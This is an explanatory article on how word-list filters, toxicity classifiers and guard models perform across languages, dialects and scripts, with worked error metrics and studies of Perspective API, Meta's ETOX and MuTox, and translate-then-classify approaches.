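# Word lists and toxicity classifiers across languages, dialects and scripts

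## What text filters do and how their errors are counted

Text filters are programs that determine whether a piece of writing may appear, stay up or be passed on. Online services depend on them because users write more than any staff could read. Roblox (2025) reported an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day on its games platform. Some filters look for forbidden words, while others are statistical models trained on labelled examples to detect likely abuse. Developers designed and tested most of these tools in English.

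Every filter sometimes flags harmless text, which is called over-blocking, and sometimes fails to flag harmful text, which is called missed harm. Both mistakes happen in English, but they disproportionately affect people who write in other languages, in dialects, in mixtures of languages or in unexpected scripts. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that both mistakes happen because filters rely on vocabulary and surface form, while the harm lies in what a message does. They concede that this is partly inference, since the best evidence of over-blocking comes from varieties of English and the best evidence of missed harm from languages with little data.

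### Where filters sit

In newspaper comment sections, filters mostly sort comments for human moderators. Jigsaw (2021) reported that The New York Times built a tool that orders comments for its moderators and approves those most likely to pass a manual review. Coral, a commenting system for news sites, by default warns writers when a comment scores above 0.8 out of 1 for toxicity and lets them revise it, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. If the revised comment still scores above 0.8, it waits in a queue for a moderator. Jigsaw also cites a controlled study with the newspaper group McClatchy in which 40% of users changed their comment after such feedback.

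*Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million moderation decisions by eight very large platforms in Europe, found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically. The public database behind the analysis lacks language-specific data, so nobody can use it to check whether Polish speakers lose more harmless posts than French speakers.

Game chat moves too fast for a moderator to review messages before players see them. Roblox's filter has milliseconds to check each message, and it replaces blocked text with a row of hash marks. Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reported that the platform could detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chats but still had no effective tools for Arabic. Roblox has disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates.

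In a chatbot, a filter can check the user's prompt before it reaches the model and the model's reply before it reaches the user.

Developers may also filter web text before training a language model on it, scoring the text and dropping whatever is rated toxic. According to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Google's comment-scoring service to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. People whose web pages are dropped from a training set get no notice, unlike a player who sees a message turn into hash marks.

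### Word lists, toxicity classifiers and guard models

A word list, or blocklist, is a set of terms that software uses to flag, hide or delete any text containing one of them. Anyone who has the list can see why a post disappeared, and a moderator can add a term in seconds. But the software doesn't take the rest of the sentence into account.

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how abusive a text is, usually from 0 to 1. To build one, developers collect many comments, have people label each as toxic or not, and train the model to reproduce the labels. The model can then score sentences that nobody labelled, and the same word can raise the score in one sentence but not in another. What the model learns depends on whose comments the developers collected and who labelled them.

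A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt, a reply or a post breaks a written safety policy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard model from the chip company NVIDIA, trained in 12 languages. The model accepts a user's prompt, an image and a chatbot's reply, and returns the label "safe" or "unsafe". On request, it also lists the violated categories. Operators can also supply their own policy in ordinary prose.

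The main practical difference between a guard model and a classifier is that a guard model's operator can change what counts as abuse by editing a paragraph, while a classifier's owner needs new labels and new training. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, see a drawback in this, because whoever writes the paragraph then defines harm.

Services combine these approaches. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a filter with three parts: rules that can block new kinds of violation within minutes of a real-world event, small specialised models, and very large models that take over when the small ones are uncertain. The large models use context better, but they are too slow to handle live chat alone, and their mistakes often add to the number of harmless messages blocked.

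### Profanity, toxicity and hate speech

Profanity, toxicity and hate speech are different things, and many disputes about filters come from confusing them. A text is profane if it contains a swear word. Toxicity concerns rudeness and its likely effect on a conversation, so "You are an idiot" is toxic but not profane. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and it can do so in polite words.

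A word list has to treat "That's a great fucking idea" and "What is it with you fucking women?" alike because both contain the same swear word, even though the first is friendly and the second expresses hostility towards a group. Sabadin and colleagues reproduce both sentences from HateCheck, a public set of short test cases for hate-speech detection.

Researchers have also confused the categories. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study a single toxicity classifier. In some of those papers, researchers used toxicity scores to study hate speech or political incivility without mentioning the difference.

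The choice of category also determines what counts as an error. Roblox bans swearing, so its filter is right to flag the sentence about the great idea, but the same flag would be a false alarm on a forum that bans only hate speech. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule the testers used.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a service receives 1,000 posts, and careful human readers agree that 50 of them are harmful. The service runs its filter on all the posts and gets the following (invented) result.

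| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless posts | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| All posts | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the filter flags, here 38 out of 950, or 4%. The miss rate is the share of harmful posts it fails to flag, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 40 out of 78, or about 51%. Users who write harmless posts would think this filter fairly good, since 96% of those posts go through, but a moderator reviewing the flagged posts would find that nearly half are harmless.

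If the filter is a classifier, the figures also depend on the threshold, the score above which the service flags a post. Suppose the table shows results for a threshold of 0.8. At 0.6, the filter might catch 46 of the harmful posts and flag 95 of the harmless ones. The miss rate falls from 20% to 8%, the false-positive rate rises from 4% to 10%, and precision drops to 33%. The right setting depends on the service. Roblox, whose audience includes children and teenagers, trains its systems to miss fewer harmful messages and accepts that they will remove some harmless ones. A newspaper that opens its comments to encourage debate might well accept more misses so that it removes fewer harmless comments.

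Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all posts that are harmful, which the filter's designers do not control. Prevalence is 5% in the table but can be far lower on real services. Roblox reported that its systems detected violations in as little as 0.01% of the roughly one trillion pieces of content that users uploaded between February and December 2024. The true prevalence may be higher, since this figure counts only detected violations. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a million posts contain 100 harmful ones. A filter with the table's error rates would catch 80 of them and also flag almost 40,000 harmless posts, for a precision of 0.2%. The same filter would have a precision of 95% on a test set in which half the examples are harmful, so precision on a balanced test set predicts very little about precision on a live service.

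AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on the threshold. Pairing each of the 50 harmful posts with each of the 950 harmless ones gives 47,500 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the harmful post has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. If a classifier has a high AUC but bad error rates, its owner can move the threshold. If the AUC is close to 0.5, no threshold will help, because the scores hardly separate harmful posts from harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues used AUC to distinguish these problems when they compared five open systems, including a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and two guard models, in eleven languages. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

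Companies often publish one of these figures without the others. Social Media Today reported that in the second half of 2025, TikTok's automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review, at a precision of 97.6%. That precision suggests that few posts were taken down by mistake, but it doesn't measure how much harmful material stayed up. Roblox's 98% for English chat implies a miss rate as low as 2% for one type of violation, but it doesn't show how many innocent messages the filter blocked. EU law requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission.

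### Languages, dialects and scripts

An overall rate can also hide a large difference between groups of users. Suppose 50 of the 950 harmless posts in the table were in Swahili, and the filter flagged 10 of them. Its false-positive rate would be 20% for Swahili and about 3% for everything else, but still 4% overall. To find such gaps, testers have to split the posts by how people write.

A language, such as Swahili or Hindi, is a system of words and grammar that a community shares. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary or spelling. In African American English, for example, "she be working" means that she works regularly. A script is a set of written characters. Hindi normally uses Devanagari, and English uses Latin letters. Transliteration means writing a language in another script. Text transliterated into Latin letters is called romanised, as when someone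 types the Hindi greeting नमस्ते as "namaste".

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages within one conversation or sentence. "Kal meeting hai, please be on time" begins with a mostly Hindi clause ("there is a meeting tomorrow") and ends in English. The Hindi is also romanised, and this combination is common enough to have its own name, Hinglish.

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled examples for training. It can still have millions of speakers, as Tigrinya does in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Most languages are low-resource to some degree. Sabadin and colleagues note that the world has more than 7,000 languages, and the broadest guard model they mention, Qwen3Guard, is reported to cover 119.

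### Perspective API

Many of the studies that measured filter errors tested Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 and has offered for free ever since. (An API is an interface that lets one program use another.) A website sends Perspective a short text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. The service receives no information about who wrote the text, who it was addressed to, or what it was a reply to.

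Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues found that the labelling instructions were looser. Annotators could label a comment toxic for either its rudeness or its likely effect, so the model learned from labels that do not quite match the published definition. Perspective also gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language, although most research has used only the main toxicity score.

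The meaning of a score is disputed. Perspective's documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, says a score of 0.8 indicates that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading. They write that Jigsaw adjusted the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and that the result corresponds neither to agreement among readers nor to how common abuse is. The dispute is about calibration, which is how closely a model's scores match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the comments it scores at 0.8 are toxic. A classifier can be well calibrated in one language and badly calibrated in another, so the same score can mean different things in each. Retraining also made Perspective's scores from different times hard to compare.

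By February 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day in six European languages. It now covers 18 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Hindi, and lists Hinglish separately from Hindi. Both publishers and researchers have adopted it. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 compared other systems against Perspective, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 used it to filter training text, and 18 critiqued it.

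Perspective's prominence skews the evidence. Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and its own findings of bias, which gave outsiders plenty to examine. Hartmann and colleagues warn that nothing comparable exists for closed competitors, so the amount of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than those competitors.

Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone product of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets. After the shutdown, researchers will be able to consult those scores but not use the model to score new text.

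## How word lists are compiled and matched in different languages

A word-list filter converts text to a standard form, splits it into words, compares the words with the list and acts on any match. The first two steps cause little trouble in English, which has few accents and puts spaces between words. In many other languages, errors in these steps make even a good list fail.

### Standardising the characters

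People write the same word in capitals, without accents or with extra letters, sometimes to get past a filter. Software therefore usually changes capitals to lower case, and may strip accents and ignore repeated letters. Each of these changes can turn a harmless word into a rude one.

Turkish has two versions of the letter i, one with a dot and one without, and the capital of the dotless ı is I. Software that lowercases text by English rules changes I to i. The phrase SIK SIK ("often") then becomes "sik sik", and "sik" is a vulgar word for penis. Stripping accents causes a similar problem in Spanish, where it turns "año" ("year") into "ano" ("anus").

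The English profanity patterns in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) allow repeated letters, so they also match "shiiit". This can cause false matches in Finnish, where the length of a sound changes the meaning. "Kusi" means "piss" and "kuusi" means "six", so a pattern for "kusi" that allows repeated letters also matches "kuusi".

Some filters also compare words by sound. In 2008 the free wireless service in Whakatāne, a town in New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name because its filter matched the sound of "whak" to an English swear word. In Māori, "wh" is usually pronounced like an f.

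### Splitting the text into words

Most software splits a text at spaces and punctuation marks. Thai, Lao, Khmer, Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a whole clause comes out as one long "word" that matches nothing on the list.

Hindi uses spaces, but matching tools can still split its words in the wrong places. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, a vowel that follows a consonant is usually written as a sign attached to that consonant. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, classes these signs as marks, not letters. Some common matching tools, including the standard one in the programming language Python, treat marks as breaks between words, so they cut हिन्दी ("Hindi") into the bare consonants ह, न and द. An entry on a Hindi list may then never match, or it may match inside a longer, unrelated word because the tool places a word break before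 a vowel sign.

Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, used Meta's word lists for 200 languages to find insults that a translation system had added to harmless sentences. They had to drop 27 languages because splitting the text at non-word characters did not separate the words properly. Five are from Southeast Asia (Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Shan and Thai) and the other 22 are from South Asia, among them Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu.

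Missing spaces explain the problem in languages like Thai. Most of the South Asian languages put spaces between words, so the vowel signs are the more likely cause there. Kashmiri stayed in the study when written in Arabic script, which also suggests that the problem lies in the script and not in the language. The team tried SentencePiece, a program that learns from a large body of text which strings of characters to treat as units, but it did not solve the problem. The problem also affects widely spoken languages such as Hindi and Bengali, which each have hundreds of millions of speakers.

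### Whole words and substrings

Substring matching finds a listed string wherever it appears in a text, even inside another word. ETOX, the program that Costa-jussà and colleagues used with Meta's lists, instead uses whole-word matching, which counts an entry only if it stands alone. The entry must have a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the sentence on each side, so "ass" does not match "bass" or "assistant".

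Substring matching caused the best-known failure of word lists. In 1996 the internet provider AOL started business in the United Kingdom, and people in the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. According to Tedium (2016), customer support told one of them that the town was now called "Sconthorpe" for AOL's purposes. Such false alarms have been known as the Scunthorpe problem ever since.

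The problem has continued for decades after AOL's filter. In 2020 Twitter's anti-pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, off its list of trending topics while he dominated the news. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a Guardian report that misspellings such as #cummnings trended instead. In 2021 Facebook took down the official page of the French town of Bitche, and later apologised. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium renamed Shub-Niggurath, a monster from the Cthulhu stories, to Shub-Gorath, and gave automatic filters as a main reason.

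In Chinese, blocking a single character can also block unrelated searches. After rumours in July 2011 that the former leader Jiang Zemin had died, a block on searches for his surname, 江 ("river"), also caught searches about rivers, including the Yangtze.

Whole-word matching prevents most of these false alarms but misses more abuse, particularly in languages that build long words. Finnish joins nouns into compounds and marks their role in the sentence with endings, some of which change the stem. The table shows how both rules treat an English entry, "ass", and a Finnish one, "idiootti" ("idiot").

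| Entry | Word in the text | Whole-word matching | Substring matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ass | bass | Not flagged | Flagged wrongly |
| ass | dumbass | Missed | Flagged |
| idiootti | idiootti ("idiot") | Flagged | Flagged |
| idiootti | täysidiootti ("complete idiot") | Missed | Flagged |
| idiootti | idiootin ("the idiot's") | Missed | Missed |

The form in the last row, "idiootin", has lost a t and so no longer contains the listed word. A list's owner can add missing forms by hand. This takes little work in English, where the patterns in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* include a few endings for each swear word, such as -ing, -er and -ed. But a Finnish noun can have hundreds of forms. The alternative is stemming, in which software reduces related forms such as "fishing" and "fished" to a common stem before comparing them. A stemmer needs rules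 for each language, though, and for many low-resource languages nobody has written them.

Neither matching rule helps when a harmless word is spelled exactly like an insult in another language. "Slut" is Swedish for "end", "fart" is Danish for "speed", and "dick" is German for "thick". *The Pile* (2021), which presents a large collection of text for training language models, describes checking that text with an English profanity tool that had learned partly from word lists. The tool flagged the German article "die" in every context, so it was run only on English sentences. Services can likewise apply a separate list to each language, but the software must first identify the language, which is hard when a message is two words long.

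### Acting on a match

After a match, the software may delete the text, mask the word, refuse a username or send the text to a moderator. IFTAS, which publishes guidance for community moderators, lists restriction and human review as uses for public word lists, and urges caution with word filters in any language.

Errors in this step are most visible when filters replace words automatically. Filters that swapped "ass" for "butt" without checking for word boundaries turned "classic" into "clbuttic". Human review is safer if the moderator can read the language. If nobody on the staff reads Tigrinya, they must either leave flagged Tigrinya posts unreviewed or guess.

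### Three multilingual lists

Most multilingual lists started in one language and spread to others by translation, donation or copying. *A Multi-Lingual Dictionary of Dirty Words* (Sjöbergh and Araki, 2008) describes an early list of about 3,200 words in several languages, with more in English than in any other.

One of the most widely copied lists comes from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which wanted to keep rude words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. In the introduction to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, Shutterstock admits that the choice of words is subjective and gives the test it applied: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for search suggestions, because a user who gets no suggestion can still type the word. But it is much broader than a test for abusive words, and other people have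 since used the list for quite different purposes, including filtering the text that trains language models.

Shutterstock invited the public to add words, particularly in languages other than English, and the list grew to more than 25 languages. The additions followed no fixed procedure. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) counts 403 words in the English part, against 958 in another popular list presented as containing the words Google bans. *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that merges many lists from around the web, describes the original as no longer maintained. It has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and its makers say native speakers still need to review the words.

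HurtLex is based on a list of more than 1,000 "words to hurt" compiled by the Italian linguist Tullio De Mauro. In *Hurtlex*, Bassignana, Basile and Patti (2018) turned the list into a database with 17 categories. They expanded it through MultiWordNet and BabelNet, which link words with the same meaning across languages, and had experts annotate the results. The project's page at the University of Turin describes the translation into more than 50 languages as semi-automatic.

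Matching words across languages by meaning brings in many that are only sometimes offensive. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes this problem in a smaller project that used BabelNet to extend 50 English entries to German, Italian, French and Spanish. The results included the Italian verb "avvitare", which means "to screw" and can refer to sex but usually refers to screws. Native speakers then removed every word that was not clearly profane, which is feasible for four languages but a large job for fifty. How well HurtLex detects abuse varies between languages.

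Meta's lists, known as Toxicity-200, cover 200 languages. Professional translators worked from an English list, with notes on what each word meant and how vulgar it was. They could add inflected forms, replace an ambiguous word with a short phrase and suggest around 40 local terms with no English equivalent. Meta made the lists to check whether its translation system added insults, not to moderate posts.

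This procedure is more careful than the other two, but English still shaped the lists. Some English insults have no equivalent in other languages, and a translator who supplies one anyway may add a harmless word. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may contain translation errors and English-centred entries, and that the available translators' backgrounds may not have been varied enough.

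Languages also differ in which ordinary words they use as insults, and word lists handle such words badly. For *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the offensive words in 1,000 toxic sentences in each of nine languages, and native speakers checked its answers. Animal names were common insults in Hindi and Amharic, and "dog" was among the five most frequent Amharic terms. A list must include the Amharic word for "dog" to catch this insult, but it will then also flag people who write about their pets.

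### How long the lists are

Half of Meta's 200 word lists have 143 entries or fewer. The shortest has 36 and the longest 6,078. Languages with many inflected forms tend to have long lists. The Czech list, for example, has 2,534 entries.

Dementieva and colleagues combined Meta's lists with others they could find, which increased the differences in length between languages. Their compilation has 133 entries for Hindi (for which Meta's list was the only source), 245 for Amharic, 247 for German, 3,390 for English, 7,360 for Ukrainian and 141,000 for Russian.

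The length of a word list is only a rough guide to its coverage. The Russian list is 40 times as long as the English one, but much of the difference probably comes from listing every inflected form and altered spelling separately. Hindi also inflects its words, so the Hindi list's coverage looks even worse than its length suggests. A list in Devanagari also cannot match romanised Hindi.

### Checking ETOX by hand

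Costa-jussà and colleagues ran ETOX on translations of 472,991 English sentences generated from templates, such as "I am a disabled parent." ETOX found no listed words in the English originals, so any it found in the translations came from the translation system. The team chose eight output languages, counting the two forms of written Chinese separately, and had a native-speaking linguist check every flagged sentence.

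| Output language | Flagged sentences | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 0% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 0% |
| French | 898 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 0.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 5.9% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 35.8% |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 29 | 59.2% |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | 0 | No flags |

The team calls the last column a false-positive rate and reports that it was below 1% in five languages. The fifth must be Traditional Chinese, where no rate can be calculated because ETOX flagged nothing.

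These figures also use an unusual denominator, dividing the wrong flags by all flagged sentences instead of by the harmless ones. They therefore equal one minus precision, which was about 64% in Western Persian and 41% in Simplified Chinese. If nearly all of the 472,991 Persian translations were harmless, the ordinary false-positive rate was about 0.09%.

The Chinese figure is based on just 49 sentences. The Persian one is based on many more, but the templates put each descriptive term into about 780 sentences, so a few ambiguous words on the list could account for most of the 427 errors. The good results need some caution too, because the team had already excluded the lists that worked worst, those for Igbo and Pangasinan, in which too many entries were offensive only in some contexts. A later study, *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*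 (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023), again left out Igbo, along with Burmese, Nepali and Assamese, because ETOX flagged too much in them. A native speaker's check in that study confirmed that the Catalan and Spanish lists are precise, with 1 wrong flag out of 232 in Catalan and 30 out of 856 in Spanish.

Precision was far lower on formal prose, where real insults are rare. When Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues repeated the check on translations of a standard set of formal sentences, ETOX flagged 37 sentences across the eight languages, 32 of them wrongly.

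The check gives little evidence of how much harm the word lists miss. Reviewers looked at no more than 300 unflagged sentences per language and counted a miss only if the sentence contained another form of a word already on the list. They had to ignore sentences they found offensive for any other reason. The highest miss rate under this definition was 2.9%, for French.

Meta had earlier tested the lists on English comments that people had labelled for toxicity, and on machine translations of those comments. The lists missed 28.5% of the toxic comments in English, 36.3% in French and 77.1% on average across the languages that the system translated reasonably well. Some insults may have disappeared in translation, which would make the lists look worse than they are, but the gap between English and the average is very large. The false-positive rate, here the share of non-toxic comments that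 were flagged, averaged 2.6%, against 6.6% in English.

### ETOX against a trained detector

Two years later Meta compared ETOX with a trained model. For *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) collected short speech recordings in 30 languages, 20,000 each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of the others. Native-level speakers marked the toxic ones. The team trained a detector, also called MuTox, on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest. ETOX cannot process sound, so the team ran it on automatic transcripts. They also ran a version of MuTox on transcripts.

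ETOX had an average F1 score of 0.19, and MuTox had 0.38. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and the share of harmful items caught into one number between 0 and 1. On the test set, ETOX missed 65% of the toxic recordings, and only 17% of its flags were right. The transcript version of MuTox missed 42%, with its threshold set so that at least 30% of its flags were right in nearly every language.

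Results varied widely by language. ETOX caught none of the 278 toxic recordings in Urdu and 1% of those in Hindi, while MuTox caught 92% and 79%. In Mandarin, ETOX caught none and MuTox caught 16%. In Finnish, ETOX caught 89% of the toxic recordings, almost as many as MuTox and more than would be expected for a language with long strings of endings, but 83% of the recordings it flagged were not toxic. In Turkish, which also has long strings of endings, ETOX caught 16%.

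These figures probably overstate ETOX's performance. The team used ETOX to choose some of the recordings, so speech with listed words was more common in the test than in ordinary conversation. Transcription errors may have had the opposite effect, since a list cannot match a swear word that the software transcribed incorrectly.

How much ETOX caught also depended on the type of abuse. It caught more than 80% of profanity but did much worse on hate speech and on threats and bullying, which often contain no listed word, a problem that longer lists would not fix.

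### The case for lists

Because a word list can be inspected, its owner can work out which entries cause the most false alarms. Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues did this for English. Of the 110 listed words that appeared in their recordings, 59 correctly indicated toxicity more than 40% of the time. The mild insults "stupid" and "fool" were among the worst entries because they appeared often and the annotators rarely considered them toxic. Deleting those two entries would remove many false alarms, whereas retraining a classifier to avoid them might also change its scores for other sentences.

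Lists also take little computing power, and for plain profanity they can perform as well as much larger systems. Dementieva and colleagues compared ways of rewriting rude sentences politely. In Chinese, Arabic and Amharic, deleting the listed words scored higher than every other automatic method, including GPT-4 as it was in May 2024. The test favored deletion because it covered only vulgar language and the team had used a keyword list to select the Chinese sentences. Still, a service that only needs to mask swear words has a very similar task.

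One argument for word lists is that they cover languages that have no classifier, but this argument has become weaker. In 2022, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues wrote that trained classifiers were available only for English and a few other languages. The text version of the MuTox classifier can accept 200 languages, although Meta tested it in only 30, and it works tolerably in languages for which it had no labelled training data. When trained only on English and Spanish, it still detected 42% of the toxic recordings in the other 28 languages from their transcripts.

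That leaves thousands of languages that no such model covers. A few native speakers of one of these languages can write a first list without any labelled examples. They can start with the words their own community uses as insults, which translators working from an English list may never think to add.

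## How toxicity classifiers are extended beyond English

A toxicity classifier can catch insults missing from a word list, but only if its training examples included something similar. Most labelled examples are in English. To cover another language, developers can train a multilingual model mainly on English labels, translate each text into English before scoring it, collect labelled text in the new language, or use a large language model as a judge.

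### Training a classifier

Ideally, developers take the training comments from the kind of service that will use the classifier. Several people label each comment, and the share who choose "toxic" can serve as the target score. If four of five people label a comment toxic, its target score is 0.8.

The model turns each comment into numbers and combines them into a score, using millions of adjustable values called parameters. Training software compares the score with the target and changes the parameters slightly to bring the two closer. After many repetitions, developers test the model on labelled comments they kept out of training.

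The model can learn any pattern that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to abuse. If every training comment about football happens to be toxic, the model may give high toxicity scores to any comment about football.

Most developers now start with a model already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, usually by predicting hidden parts of it. After this step, called pretraining, the model needs far fewer labelled comments. Developers then train it further on those comments, which is called fine-tuning.

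### Cutting text into tokens

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, each of which has its own list of numbers in the model. Most tokenisers use a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and single characters. Developers build this vocabulary with software that finds frequent strings in a large body of text. "Friend" would probably get its own token, while "unfriendliness" might become "un", "friend" and "liness".

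Languages that are rare in that body of text get few entries in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits their words into many more pieces. In the worst case, it falls back on bytes, the units in which computers store text. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for an Arabic letter and three for a Devanagari, Thai or common Chinese character. The Hindi greeting नमस्ते takes up 18 bytes, while its romanised form "namaste" takes up 7.

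A classifier's task is harder when the tokeniser splits words into many small pieces. The classifier can link a one-token insult to toxicity directly, but it must learn a ten-token insult as a sequence, usually from fewer examples. Longer sequences also take more computing and reach the model's length limit sooner. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) counts early tokenisers among the major obstacles to safety in many languages, because their designers did not allow for the world's range of scripts and word forms. Disguised spellings cause a similar problem in English, because "1d!ot" breaks into fragments that rarely occur in insults.

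### Perspective's character-based model

Jigsaw tried to avoid these problems by dropping the fixed vocabulary. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that takes bytes as its input. At each position, the model computes a weighted sum of blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, with a weight for each block size. It then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence. The model learns the weights in training, so fine-tuning it on new material such as emoji can change how it groups the bytes.

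Jigsaw pretrained the model on equal parts of multilingual web text and online comments, drawing on a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then fine-tuned the model on 38 million labelled records, with a heavy emphasis on English. To create these records, it took comments that websites had sent to Perspective, translated them into several languages and had people label the results.

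The table compares AUCs on comments from Perspective's own traffic for the larger version of the new model and two models with fixed vocabularies. One is a version of BERT, an older Google language model, that Jigsaw had adapted to online comments. The other is mT5, a general multilingual model about the same size as the new one.

| Model | Input | English | Japanese | Romanised Hindi | Average of 12 languages |
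|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted BERT | Fixed vocabulary | 0.982 | 0.649 | 0.832 | 0.840 |
| mT5 | Fixed vocabulary | 0.973 | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.906 |
| New Perspective model | Bytes | 0.977 | 0.896 | 0.968 | 0.919 |

The adapted BERT did best in English but poorly in Japanese. On average, mT5 came close to the new model despite its fixed vocabulary, so the switch to bytes probably explains only a small part of the improvement over BERT.

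Reading text as bytes helped more clearly with disguised spelling. Lees and colleagues replaced letters in English comments with look-alikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". The models performed about equally well on the original comments, but the byte-based one did better at every replacement rate, up to half of all letters.

Even so, a byte-based model handles less text at a time in some scripts than in others. A block of four bytes can hold four English letters but only one Devanagari character. The model's training examples had a limit of 512 bytes, enough for about 500 characters of English but fewer than 200 of Hindi.

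In December 2021 Jigsaw launched the new model for ten more languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Czech. According to Lees and colleagues, all its earlier candidates for these languages had been too inaccurate, too biased or too slow.

### Multilingual encoders

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. Developers pretrain multilingual encoders, such as XLM-RoBERTa, on text in about a hundred languages. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, even if one is in English and the other in Thai. After developers fine-tune the encoder on labelled English comments, it can also score Thai comments without any labelled Thai examples. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. Meta's MuTox relied on it for languages without labelled recordings.

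In 2020 Jigsaw ran a public competition in which it gave entrants labelled comments only in English and tested their systems in Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Turkish. The winners reached an AUC of 0.954 by combining several large models, which Lees and colleagues estimate had more than 5 billion parameters. Jigsaw's byte-based model later reached 0.937 with 268 million. Many entrants translated the English comments to get training data in the other languages, and Jigsaw also trained its own model on such translations. All six languages have plenty of text online, so these scores do not show how well transfer works in languages with less, such as Amharic.

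A classifier can accept text in a language but classify it poorly. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested an open classifier that nominally covers 102 languages. Its developers had fine-tuned a multilingual encoder on Jigsaw's comments. The classifier's AUC was 0.81 in Russian, 0.64 in Ukrainian and 0.57 in Thai, the last only slightly better than guessing.

Transfer from English works worst for languages that were rare in the pretraining text and for insults that have no English counterpart. "Dog" is a common insult in Amharic but is rarely used as one in English comments, so a classifier trained on those comments may miss it.

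### Translating into English first

A service can also translate a Thai comment into English and pass the result to an English classifier. It then needs no labelled Thai comments, and it can replace the translator or the classifier separately. But every message has to go through two models, and the classifier cannot detect an insult that the translator has softened or mistranslated.

Bell and colleagues compared translation with direct classification in 17 languages. They used ten collections of human-written, human-labelled texts, eight open classifiers and five translation systems. For each language, they reported the AUC of the best available combination. They distinguished between classifiers trained on data from the same source as the test and classifiers trained on other data, because most services have no labelled data of their own. The table leaves out six languages in which no method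 beat guessing.

| Language | Direct, trained on the same source | Direct, trained on other data | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| Arabic (Levantine) | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese (Brazilian) | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
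| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
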